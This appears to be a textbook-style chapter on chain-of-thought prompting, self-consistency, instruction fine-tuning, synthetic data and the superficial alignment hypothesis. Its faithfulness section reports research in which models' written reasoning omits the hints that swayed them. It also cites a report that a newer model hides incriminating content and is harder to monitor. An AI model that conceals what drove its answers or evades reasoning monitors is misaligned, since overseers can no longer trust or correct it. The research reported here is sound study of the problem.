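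Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, give an example of reasoning steps that came too late. They asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B how much water there is in a mixture of two drinks. The model first gave a wrong answer, 16 litres, and a few lines later calculated the right one, 15. It then added spurious steps and returned to 16 litres.

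In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a model with a fixed number of layers can in principle compute anything that a circuit of *T* logic gates can, if it writes out *T* steps. They also trained small models on problems such as finding the result of a long series of rearrangements. The models needed only a few layers when they wrote out steps, but without steps they needed many layers or failed.

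The number of steps matters too. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a model gains very little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can imitate any machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and has a fixed set of states. The claim that models can't do this without intermediate steps rests on widely believed but unproven conjectures. The proofs show only what a model could compute with the right parameters, which training may not find.

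A model may be able to reach the answer without writing out every step. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested two small models on 25 tasks. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 46% when it answered directly and 69% with written steps, and Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 52% and 77%. When they changed the activations once, at the end of the direct prompt, accuracy rose to 85% and 86% respectively, with a tenth as many tokens as the written steps took. The method can't yet be used to answer new questions, because they built each change from the model's successful and failed attempts at that same question, and telling those apart requires the correct answer. Some of the gain may come from that answer leaking into the change.

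### Taking a vote

Any single chain may contain a mistake, and sampling gives a different chain each time. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced *self-consistency*, a method that samples many chains for the same question and takes the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning. With 40 chains, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Sampling 40 chains means the model writes about 40 times as much text. The method also needs a program that can tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays.

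To see why a vote helps, suppose that five chains are independent, that each is right with probability 0.6, and that we score each one simply as right or wrong. The majority is right if at least three chains are:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4 + 0.6^5 \approx 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 \approx 0.68.$$

With 41 chains, the probability would be about 0.90. But if each chain is right with probability 0.4, a vote of five is right with probability 0.32, so voting lowers accuracy.

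In practice, wrong chains often disagree with one another, so the right answer can win the vote without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this can happen even when a model is right only 30% of the time, if its errors are diverse. For example, if the other 70% is spread evenly over seven wrong answers, 40 chains will on average give the right answer 12 votes and each wrong one 4.

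The bigger problem is that errors are correlated. All the chains come from the same model and the same prompt, so if one chain gets a question wrong, the others probably will too. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, and its wrong chains on each of the harder questions all give the same answer. A single chain is right 60% of the time on average. A vote of five is right on 99% of the first half and 16% of the second, or about 58% overall, which is slightly worse than a single chain.

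In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found a question where this happens. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, lies south of the Ajay River in India. It does, but the model answered "No" in 126 of 200 chains. At that rate, adding more chains to a vote would only make the wrong answer look more certain. A vote of five would return "No" about 73% of the time, and a vote of 41 about 96%.

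### Where the steps help

If written steps help because they let the model do more calculation, they should help most on tasks that need a lot of it. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between step-by-step and direct answers from 110 papers. The average gain from writing out steps was 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, accuracy was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

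Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets followed the same pattern. On the MMLU exam, up to 95% of the gain from step-by-step reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. Reasoning step by step mainly helped the models carry out calculations. Models did even better when they only set up the problem and passed it to a solving program, so it is usually better to let a model use a calculator or code interpreter if one is available.

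Reasoning step by step can also make a model perform worse. InstructGPT's accuracy on a set of commonsense questions fell from 68.8% to 64.6% when Kojima and colleagues added their step-by-step prompt. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports worse performance on some perception tasks for models that take images as well as text, possibly because the extra steps distract the model when the task is mainly to look.

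### When the model reasons without being asked

A base model needs worked examples or a sentence asking for steps because an answer without working is often a likely continuation of the prompt. Developers have since added a lot of step-by-step reasoning to post-training, so models now tend to write out steps for a maths problem whatever the prompt. Sprague and colleagues had to tell models to answer immediately to get direct answers for comparison. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 have learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning before they reply.

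As a result, the prompt matters less. Pushkin and colleagues gave GSM8K problems to three small models from 2024: Mathstral, which specialises in mathematics; Qwen2.5, a general model that is strong at reasoning; and Llama-3.1, a general model with no such specialisation. They tried the problem alone, the problem with Kojima's sentence, and prompts with 1 to 16 worked examples, either from the dataset or written by the model itself. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and for prompts with examples it gives the best result from any number of examples.

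| Model | Problem alone | With the sentence | Dataset examples | Model's own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

The sentence still added 14 points for Llama but only about 2 for each of the other models. Examples from the dataset lowered Mathstral's accuracy by almost 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues think that imitating someone else's style and format distracts a model that already has its own way of solving problems. The models' own examples did not cause such a drop, which supports this explanation.

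The marking method can exaggerate the effect. With one dataset example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the dataset's format and 86.9% when the model had to restate its answer as a single number. This is less of a problem for the figures in the table, since the best scores with examples all used the second method.

These are small models on one easy benchmark, but *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* came to a similar conclusion about worked examples. Lennart Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School also found that chain-of-thought prompting was losing value in their 2025 report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. Chain-of-thought prompting is still worth trying with a base model or a small general one. With a model that reasons by default, it is sensible to try the plain question first and add worked examples only if a test shows that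 they help.

Developers now also have some of the control that users once had. In 2022, a user who wanted a model to reason in steps had to ask for them, and could include examples of how they should look. Now the developer's training largely determines whether and how a model reasons, although users can ask for a short answer and some products let them limit the length of the reasoning.

### Does the stated reasoning explain the answer?

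Wei and colleagues suggested that a chain of thought can help people see how a model reached its answer and where it went wrong. This requires the reasoning to be *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what actually led to the answer. Sensible reasoning can still be unfaithful if the model would have given the same answer for some other reason.

To test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, researchers usually add something to the prompt that sways the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reordered the options in their prompt examples so that the right answer was always (A), or suggested an answer to the question. Across 13 tasks, this lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible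 arguments for the wrong answers and hardly ever mentioned the pattern or the suggestion.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

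*Lie to Me*, a preprint by Young (2026), extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public. The models answered 498 questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, a Stanford professor's opinion 53.9%, and a claim that they had chosen the hinted answer before 35.5%.

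The rates depend heavily on how one measures them. Young used another language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. A second method, which combined keywords with a panel of three models, gave 82.6% overall and raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. He didn't check either method against human judgements. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's test, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. He ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance.

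People who see only the final reply learn even less. In a rougher keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of traces and no final replies.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. Arcuschin and colleagues wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X, and looked for models that consistently gave the same answer to both. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres when it correctly answered that the Ajay River is not south of the Salar de Arizaro. For the reversed question, it often argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly answered "No" again.

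By their criteria, 13.5% of the pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These rates aren't directly comparable with the far worse ones from the hint tests, because they are shares of all question pairs, whereas the hint tests count only cases where a hint changed the answer. The base model Llama 3.1 70B's rate was 3.25%, so post-training can't be the only cause. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the names might simply affect which facts a model recalls. However, they could partly detect the bias in the activations before the reasoning began, which suggests that the model was already biased towards an answer.

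Reasoning can also mislead by leaving things out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases where the chain of thought contains no false statements about the cause of the model's behavior, but a reader couldn't use it to predict what the model did next.

A chain of thought is probably most informative when the model can't reach the answer without it. In a long calculation, later steps need the numbers from earlier ones, so at least part of the work has to appear in the text. On an easy question, the model may have settled on an answer before writing any reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) reports that the effect of cutting chains short or inserting mistakes into them varied widely between tasks, as measured by changes in the final answer. A developer who reads the reasoning to catch misbehaviour also has to consider what the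 model leaves out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with more control over its chain of thought and less tendency to include incriminating information.

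## Fine-tuning on instructions and answers

Instruction fine-tuning moves some of a prompt's work into the model's parameters, so that a bare request is enough to get an answer.

### From a pair of texts to a training step

A training example might pair the request to translate "The small dog" into French with the answer "Le petit chien". One pair has very little effect on the model, so the developer first has to collect thousands or millions of them, covering many kinds of request.

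The next step is to put each pair into a *chat template*, a fixed layout that shows who wrote each part of the text. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), lists three traditional roles: *system* for the deployer's instructions, *user* for the person's messages and *assistant* for the model's replies. Special tokens mark the start and end of each message, and the role's name follows the start token. In Lambert's example, the system message describes a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The formatted text ends with a token that opens the assistant's message, and the model continues from there until it produces the end token.

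A chatbot therefore still continues a text, but the text is now always a dialogue in which the assistant speaks next. Anyone who runs the model later has to use the same template, since the markers get their meaning from this training.

Training uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, except that only the answer's tokens count. If $A$ is the set of positions that belong to the answer, the loss is

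$$L = -\frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{t \in A} \ln P(w_t \mid w_{<t}).$$

The model still receives the system message and the request as input, because they are part of $w_{<t}$, the text before position $t$. Leaving their tokens out of the sum (*masking* them) trains the model to write answers rather than to predict what users will ask. In a conversation with several replies, developers include either all the assistant's messages or only the last one in the sum.

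Suppose that each word of "Le petit chien" is one token and the end marker is a fourth, and that the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.25. The loss is

$$L = \frac{-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.8 - \ln 0.9 - \ln 0.25}{4} \approx \frac{0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 + 1.39}{4} \approx 0.60.$$

The end marker contributes more than half of this loss. Its low probability is realistic, because base models tend to keep writing after they have answered. In Lambert's example, Meta's very large base model Llama 3.1 405B correctly completes a sentence about who was the US president in 2006, then continues with scraps of unrelated political news. If training raises the end marker's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.43, and the chance of sampling exactly this answer doubles from 9% to 18%.

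The developer also has to choose how many times to go through the data (the number of *epochs*) and how far each step moves the parameters (the *learning rate*). With too little training, the model keeps continuing requests instead of answering them, and with too much it starts to memorise the training answers. One to three epochs is common, but there is no standard learning rate. Google's FLAN and a rival model, T0, both from 2021, used the same optimisation method with learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.001, a more than thirtyfold difference. Developers usually try several settings and compare the results on examples kept out of training.

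Those examples show whether the model has learned its training tasks, but a chatbot will also get requests that nobody anticipated. To test how well FLAN handled unfamiliar types of task, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted its datasets into twelve groups by type of task and left out a whole group at a time. For example, before testing whether the model could judge if one sentence follows from another, they removed all datasets of that type from its training, along with those on recognising paraphrases, which are too similar. They trained a separate model for each group they tested.

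### Rewriting existing datasets

Researchers already had hundreds of datasets with correct answers for tasks such as translation, summarising and sentiment classification. To turn one into instruction data, someone writes a few templates with blanks and a program fills them in from the dataset. Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so a sentiment dataset also yielded requests to write a film review.

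They fine-tuned a Google base model with 137 billion parameters on this data, which took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores. Without examples in the prompt, the resulting model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when they used the template that worked best on a separate set of cases. On ten datasets, it also beat GPT-3 when only GPT-3 was given examples. The training helped much less on tasks that consist of finishing a sentence, where an instruction adds little. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tasks.

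T0 came from a large collaboration whose 36 prompt writers could be as creative as they liked. In one of their prompts, a website administrator asks whether two posts are similar enough to merge. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, report that T0, with 11 billion parameters, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from task types T0 had not trained on. They used T0's median score across all the prompts for each dataset, which is a stricter test than using its score on the best prompt.

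*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) used many more tasks and longer instructions. Its 88 contributors assembled 1,616 tasks in 55 languages, with definitions averaging 57 words, compared with 8 in FLAN. Models were scored on 119 new English tasks by *ROUGE-L*, which measures from 0 to 100 how much of the correct answer's wording the output reproduces in the same order. Given a definition and two examples in the prompt, the paper's 11-billion-parameter model, Tk-Instruct, scored 62.0. InstructGPT, sixteen times as large, scored 52.1, and a model fine-tuned directly on the test tasks scored 74.3. Tk-Instruct had the advantage of being trained on instructions in the same format as the test.

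Google then merged most of these collections into one with 1,836 tasks and added examples with chains of thought. In 2022, Hyung Won Chung and colleagues used it to turn PaLM into Flan-PaLM, which set records on several benchmarks, and to make Flan-T5, a family of public models. These range from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, according to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models.

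In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained the same three-billion-parameter base model on different collections to check how much of the improvement came from the data. On the MMLU exam, with no examples in the prompt, the model scored 50.3% with the new collection, 46.1% with an extended version of T0's data, 41.4% with the original FLAN data and 35.6% with Super-NaturalInstructions. The low score with Super-NaturalInstructions shows that a large number of tasks is not enough by itself. When they removed the tasks made by swapping inputs and outputs from the new collection, the score fell from 50.3% to 41.7%.

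They also found that training requests with examples in the prompt and requests without them each improved performance on both kinds, even in a small model, where one might expect a trade-off. When all the training requests came without examples, MMLU accuracy dropped from 52.4% to 38.7% on test prompts with examples, and from 50.3% to 47.3% on test prompts without them.

### Answers from people and answers from models

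Rewritten datasets mostly contain tasks that researchers find interesting and easy to mark. Chatbot users want letters, travel plans and explanations, and someone has to write good answers to these requests from scratch. Such datasets are small because the work is slow and expensive. Lambert mentions No Robots, a set of about 10,000 human-written examples, as typical of the best data available soon after ChatGPT's release. The well-known LIMA dataset is even smaller.

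The cheap alternative is to generate the data with a language model. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, started from 175 tasks they had written. They repeatedly prompted GPT-3 with eight instructions, six of their own and two it had generated earlier, and had it continue the list. They then used few-shot prompts to get inputs and answers for the new instructions, and threw out duplicates, near-duplicates and obviously broken cases. This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, and they fine-tuned GPT-3 on these for two epochs.

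One of the researchers checked 200 examples from the data and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable, and only 54% of the examples were right in every part. Even so, fine-tuning on this data raised GPT-3's ROUGE-L score from 6.8 to 39.9 on the 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, where the model was given only a definition of each task. An early version of InstructGPT, which was trained on private user requests and human-written answers, scored 40.8.

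Alpaca, from 2023, used the same recipe with a stronger teacher model. Its makers fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples. The answers in those examples came from text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model that already followed instructions, as *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) recounts. Training on another model's outputs is a form of *distillation*.

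| Data | Where the answers came from | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | existing datasets | 62 datasets, 4.4 million examples |
| T0's prompt collection | existing datasets | 62 datasets, 12 million examples |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | mostly existing datasets | 1,616 tasks, 5 million examples |
| Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM | existing datasets | 1,836 tasks, 15 million examples |
| No Robots | people | 10,000 examples |
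| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 52,445 instructions, 82,439 examples |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 52,000 examples |

The counts for the collections made from existing datasets are estimates by Longpre and colleagues, and researchers differ on what counts as one task.

Model-written data has since become the norm. Lambert wrote in February 2026 that large synthetic datasets work best for most tasks. About a million prompts are enough to prepare a model well for later post-training, and the benefit of adding more falls off quickly. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, used roughly that many, with answers mainly from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Developers of reasoning models also fine-tune on long chains of thought. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek took more than 100,000 of these from one of its earlier models and filtered them heavily.

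### Why training on some tasks helps with others

Practice at translation and sentiment analysis helps a model judge whether one sentence follows from another, most likely because the base model could already do much of that task and the training mainly teaches it to carry out instructions. Lambert calls this the elicitation interpretation of post-training, meaning that the training brings out abilities the base model already has.

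Self-Instruct is good evidence for this view. GPT-3 wrote nearly all of its own training data, so apart from the 175 starting tasks and the filtering, the data contained little it didn't already know. Almost half of the examples were flawed, which should do serious damage if the model is learning the tasks from the answers, but matters much less if it is learning what an answer to a request looks like.

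Wei and colleagues tested whether the instructions themselves were necessary. They trained one version of the model on bare inputs and outputs, and another with only the name of the task and dataset in front of each input. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on new types of task, so training on many tasks is not enough without the instructions. Webson and colleagues are more cautious. They cite research that questions how much a prompt's meaning contributes to its success, and take no position on why their own method works.

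Training on more tasks generally improves performance on new ones. FLAN's average score on new types of task rose as Wei and colleagues went from one group of training tasks to seven, though the sentiment group added almost nothing. In Super-NaturalInstructions, performance grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks, up to all 757 in the English training set, so each doubling gave a similar gain. Adding more examples of the same task stopped helping at around 64. At 64 examples each, 757 tasks need only about 48,000 examples, close to the size of Alpaca's dataset.

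Task variety and model size can partly substitute for each other. Wang and colleagues found that a T5 model trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, while the next larger size scored 48.4 after training on only 128 tasks. T5 is the family of Google base models from which researchers made T0, Tk-Instruct and Flan-T5. Longpre and colleagues saw the logarithmic trend continue up to 1,836 tasks for all but the smallest model. Performance on tasks included in the training peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though less for larger models. A model that has to do only a few known tasks may therefore perform better if it is trained on a narrower set.

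Larger models also gain more from the same data. According to Yang's lecture, Flan-T5's improvement over the base model grows with size. For FLAN, instruction fine-tuning helped models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse at new tasks. Wei and colleagues suggested that the training tasks had used up the small models' capacity. That can't be a general limit, since T0's training helped a model with only three billion parameters. Webson and colleagues think T5's different pretraining or their more varied prompts may explain the difference.

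Models also handle a new task more easily than a new style of instruction. T0 did well on new tasks in its own tests, but it scored only 32.3 on Super-NaturalInstructions, which uses long task definitions. Its base model scored 30.2, and copying the answer from a prompt example scored 28.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar style of the instructions caused the low score. Testing a model on real requests, as users phrase them, therefore gives developers a better idea of how it will do in practice.

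### Good style and bad facts

After Alpaca, several groups trained small public models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed that their models came close to ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

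On benchmarks, however, the imitations did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, no matter how much ChatGPT data the researchers added. This was true for MMLU, factual questions and programming problems. Using a larger base model did raise the scores. One example shows what the crowd workers missed. Asked a technical question about two learning algorithms, both ChatGPT and the imitation wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the imitation's was wrong throughout but sounded just as confident.

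The loss helps explain this. Headings, lists and a confident tone recur in thousands of answers, so the model gets more practice in producing them than in stating any particular fact, which may appear only once. A model can lower its loss a lot by learning the style, which makes its answers look better to anyone who doesn't check them. The warning sign is that human ratings rise while accuracy on questions with known answers stays flat.

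Imitation works much better for a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of one benchmark. A model trained only on these improved greatly on that benchmark and came near ChatGPT's accuracy. They also expected imitation to be a useful substitute for human-written answers when the base model is strong enough, and this has turned out to be roughly right. Current recipes rely on synthetic data, but they start from much better base models and include large amounts of data aimed at particular skills, such as mathematics and programming. The 2023 result is best read as a finding about weak base models and general chat data.

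### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

Training a model on answers that are true but new to it can also lead it to state falsehoods confidently. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) checked which facts a base version of Google's PaLM 2 already knew by asking it each question in ten few-shot prompts. For each prompt, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

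The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the point where its accuracy on other questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, it had learned most of the known training facts and few of the unknown ones, and the unknown ones had done almost no harm. The damage came later, as it memorised them. Gekhman and colleagues found that a simple formula describes the accuracy on new questions well:

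$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ is the number of known facts that the model has learned to answer in training, as a share of the whole training set, and $u$ is the same for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown and the model has learned all the known half and nothing else, the formula gives about 40.6%. If it then learns the other half too, accuracy drops to about 36.4%.

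In the most extreme case, the model trained on unknown facts alone. Its accuracy on new questions about facts it had known very well before this training fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs. When it trained on well-known facts instead, accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 98.4%.

One common explanation is that the training rewards the model for stating things it has no grounds for, so it learns to guess. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two more specific findings from earlier research. Fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers they learned for unfamiliar examples in training. They also become more likely to produce newly learned names in contexts where those names are irrelevant.

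Fifty epochs is far more than usual, and Gekhman and colleagues studied one model on short factual questions, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the problem in an ordinary chatbot. Their remedies are still sensible. A developer can stop training when accuracy on separate questions begins to fall, or test the base model first and remove the facts it never gets right. But keeping only the facts the model knows best is not a good idea, because training on facts it got right in some prompts but not in others gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for the best-known facts.

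### Forgetting

The drop from 95.6% to 55.8% is also a severe case of *forgetting*, in which training on new material damages an ability the model already had. The fine-tuning loss doesn't penalize the loss of abilities that the training answers don't use. For example, if a model trains only on English conversations, its training loss doesn't rise when it gets worse at Spanish or at writing code. High learning rates and many epochs make forgetting more likely because they move the parameters further from their pretrained values.

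To detect forgetting, the developer has to run the same tests before and after fine-tuning, including tests of abilities unrelated to the new data. A lower score doesn't prove that the ability is gone. When more chat data lowered their models' benchmark results, Gudibande and colleagues attributed this to a conflict between the conversational style of the data and what the benchmarks require. A model that has learned to reply in friendly paragraphs may lose marks on a test that expects one word. Reading some of the failed answers can help distinguish this problem from real forgetting. If the model has forgotten something, the usual remedy is to mix examples of the neglected tasks into the training data and limit how much training changes the model.

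### What a single written answer cannot teach

Better data can reduce all of these problems, but two limits come from the method itself. The first is that many requests have no single right answer. Yang's example is a request for a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper. Thousands of very different stories would be equally good, but the training example contains only one, and the loss measures only how probable the model makes that one. If the written story opens with "One" and the model gives "Daisy" a higher probability, the loss penalizes the model, even though "Daisy" may begin a better story.

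The second limit is that the loss takes no account of how bad a mistake is. Suppose that the training answer reads "*Avatar* is a fantasy TV show", another example from Yang's lecture. "Adventure" in place of "fantasy" would be fine, but "musical" would be false. Now compare two models at that position:

| Next word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| fantasy | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| adventure | 0.3 | 0.1 |
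| musical | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Both models have a loss of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, because the loss depends only on the probability of the word actually written, even though model B calls the show a musical three times as often as model A. In a medical answer, the loss could likewise treat probability placed on a synonym the same as probability placed on a wrong dose. The loss also weighs every token equally, so a fact that takes up one token in a 300-token answer has little influence on the average.

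A person comparing two complete answers can easily prefer a story that resembles none of the examples, or reject an otherwise excellent answer because of one dangerous word. This is the main reason for collecting preferences as well as answers.

### What a plain request can now do

On the 119 tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, GPT-3 scored 45.0 when the prompt contained a definition of the task and two examples, but only 6.8 with the definition alone. Wang and colleagues found that without examples it mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop when it should have. After fine-tuning on the Self-Instruct data, it scored 39.9 with the definition alone, so the training provided most of the benefit of the two examples. The user no longer has to find examples, choose their order or pay for their tokens in every call.

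A model fine-tuned on thousands of answers in the style of Lambert's pirate will talk like a pirate even with an empty system prompt. It also picks up less obvious patterns in the training answers, such as their length, their tone and which requests are declined. Whoever writes or selects those answers sets the model's defaults, and users who want something else have to ask for it.

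## How much fine-tuning adds to a good prompt

Two examples in the prompt helped GPT-3 slightly more than fine-tuning on the Self-Instruct data did, so someone with a base model and a good prompt may wonder whether to fine-tune it at all.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument that post-training adds little. Its *superficial alignment hypothesis* is that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (here, roughly, post-training) only teaches it which format to use with people. If that is right, a small set of good examples should be enough for alignment.

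"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 requests and answers. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, 50 came from Super-NaturalInstructions, and the researchers wrote the other 200. The requests varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new requests. They judged LIMA's answer to be at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Google's Bard's in 58% and that of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

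LIMA was less reliable than a commercial chatbot. Zhou and colleagues read 50 of its answers and rated half as excellent and six as failures. It responded safely to only 6 of 10 requests with malicious intent. In longer conversations, which its training data didn't include, it failed in 15 of 42 turns. After they added 30 conversations to the data, a new version failed in 1 of 46. They see this as a sign that the model already had the ability to converse, which is plausible. But the result also means that a small dataset has to cover every kind of situation where the model must behave well.

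In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, removing poor answers from the training data raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, but training on up to 16 times as many examples of the same kind didn't raise it. ChatGPT did the grading, so these results reflect its judgment of answer quality.

### An assistant without instruction data

If post-training only selects a format, a prompt should be able to do the same. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduces such a prompt, called URIAL. It opens with a description of a helpful, polite and honest assistant, followed by three questions with carefully styled answers. One question is about renewable energy, and another is about how to torture a friend who stole money. The answer to the torture question explains what is wrong with the idea and offers sympathy and better suggestions.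 The prompt has 1,011 tokens and stays the same for every request.

GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored answers to 1,000 requests on qualities such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, using a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores for three base models prompted with URIAL and for a version of each that its developer had fine-tuned.

| Base model | With URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
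|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Llama-2-7B scored 2.90 with only a plain template around the request, so the URIAL prompt closed most of the gap for the weakest model and all of it for the other two. A different set of three examples worked equally well with Mistral. Lin and colleagues say that training may still be necessary for programming, mathematics and models that act as agents.

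They also measured how much tuning had changed the choice of each token. They had Llama-2-7B-chat write answers, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The chosen token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The rest were often words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", which set the tone or introduce a refusal.

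This comparison can understate the effect of tuning. The base model was always given the tuned model's earlier words, so it never had to choose the direction of the answer itself. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and one of them may decide whether the model helps or refuses. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to chess. A weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet it could be very hard to work out which of its other moves to change, and how.

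Simple changes to a base model can greatly improve how well it follows instructions. Researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA's answers with the requests removed, so the training data didn't show which request each answer belonged to. A language model judge preferred this version's answers to those of a normally fine-tuned model 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. It preferred the base model's answers only 2.4% of the time. Training only on poems raised this to 22.9% and training only on school maths problems raised it to 23.7%, but training on chess games didn't help.

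Even without training, the base model reached 24.4% when three hand-written rules adjusted its probabilities. The rules make the end marker more likely as the answer gets longer, discourage repetition, and raise or lower the probabilities of 15 particular words by fixed amounts.

The base model apparently already connects instructions with suitable answers. Hewitt and colleagues compared the probability of the right answer to an instruction with that of a good answer to a different instruction. The right answer was more probable 80.4% of the time for the base model and 77.4% after instruction fine-tuning. Results were similar for OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in pretraining, which suggests that deliberately adding such data doesn't explain the effect.

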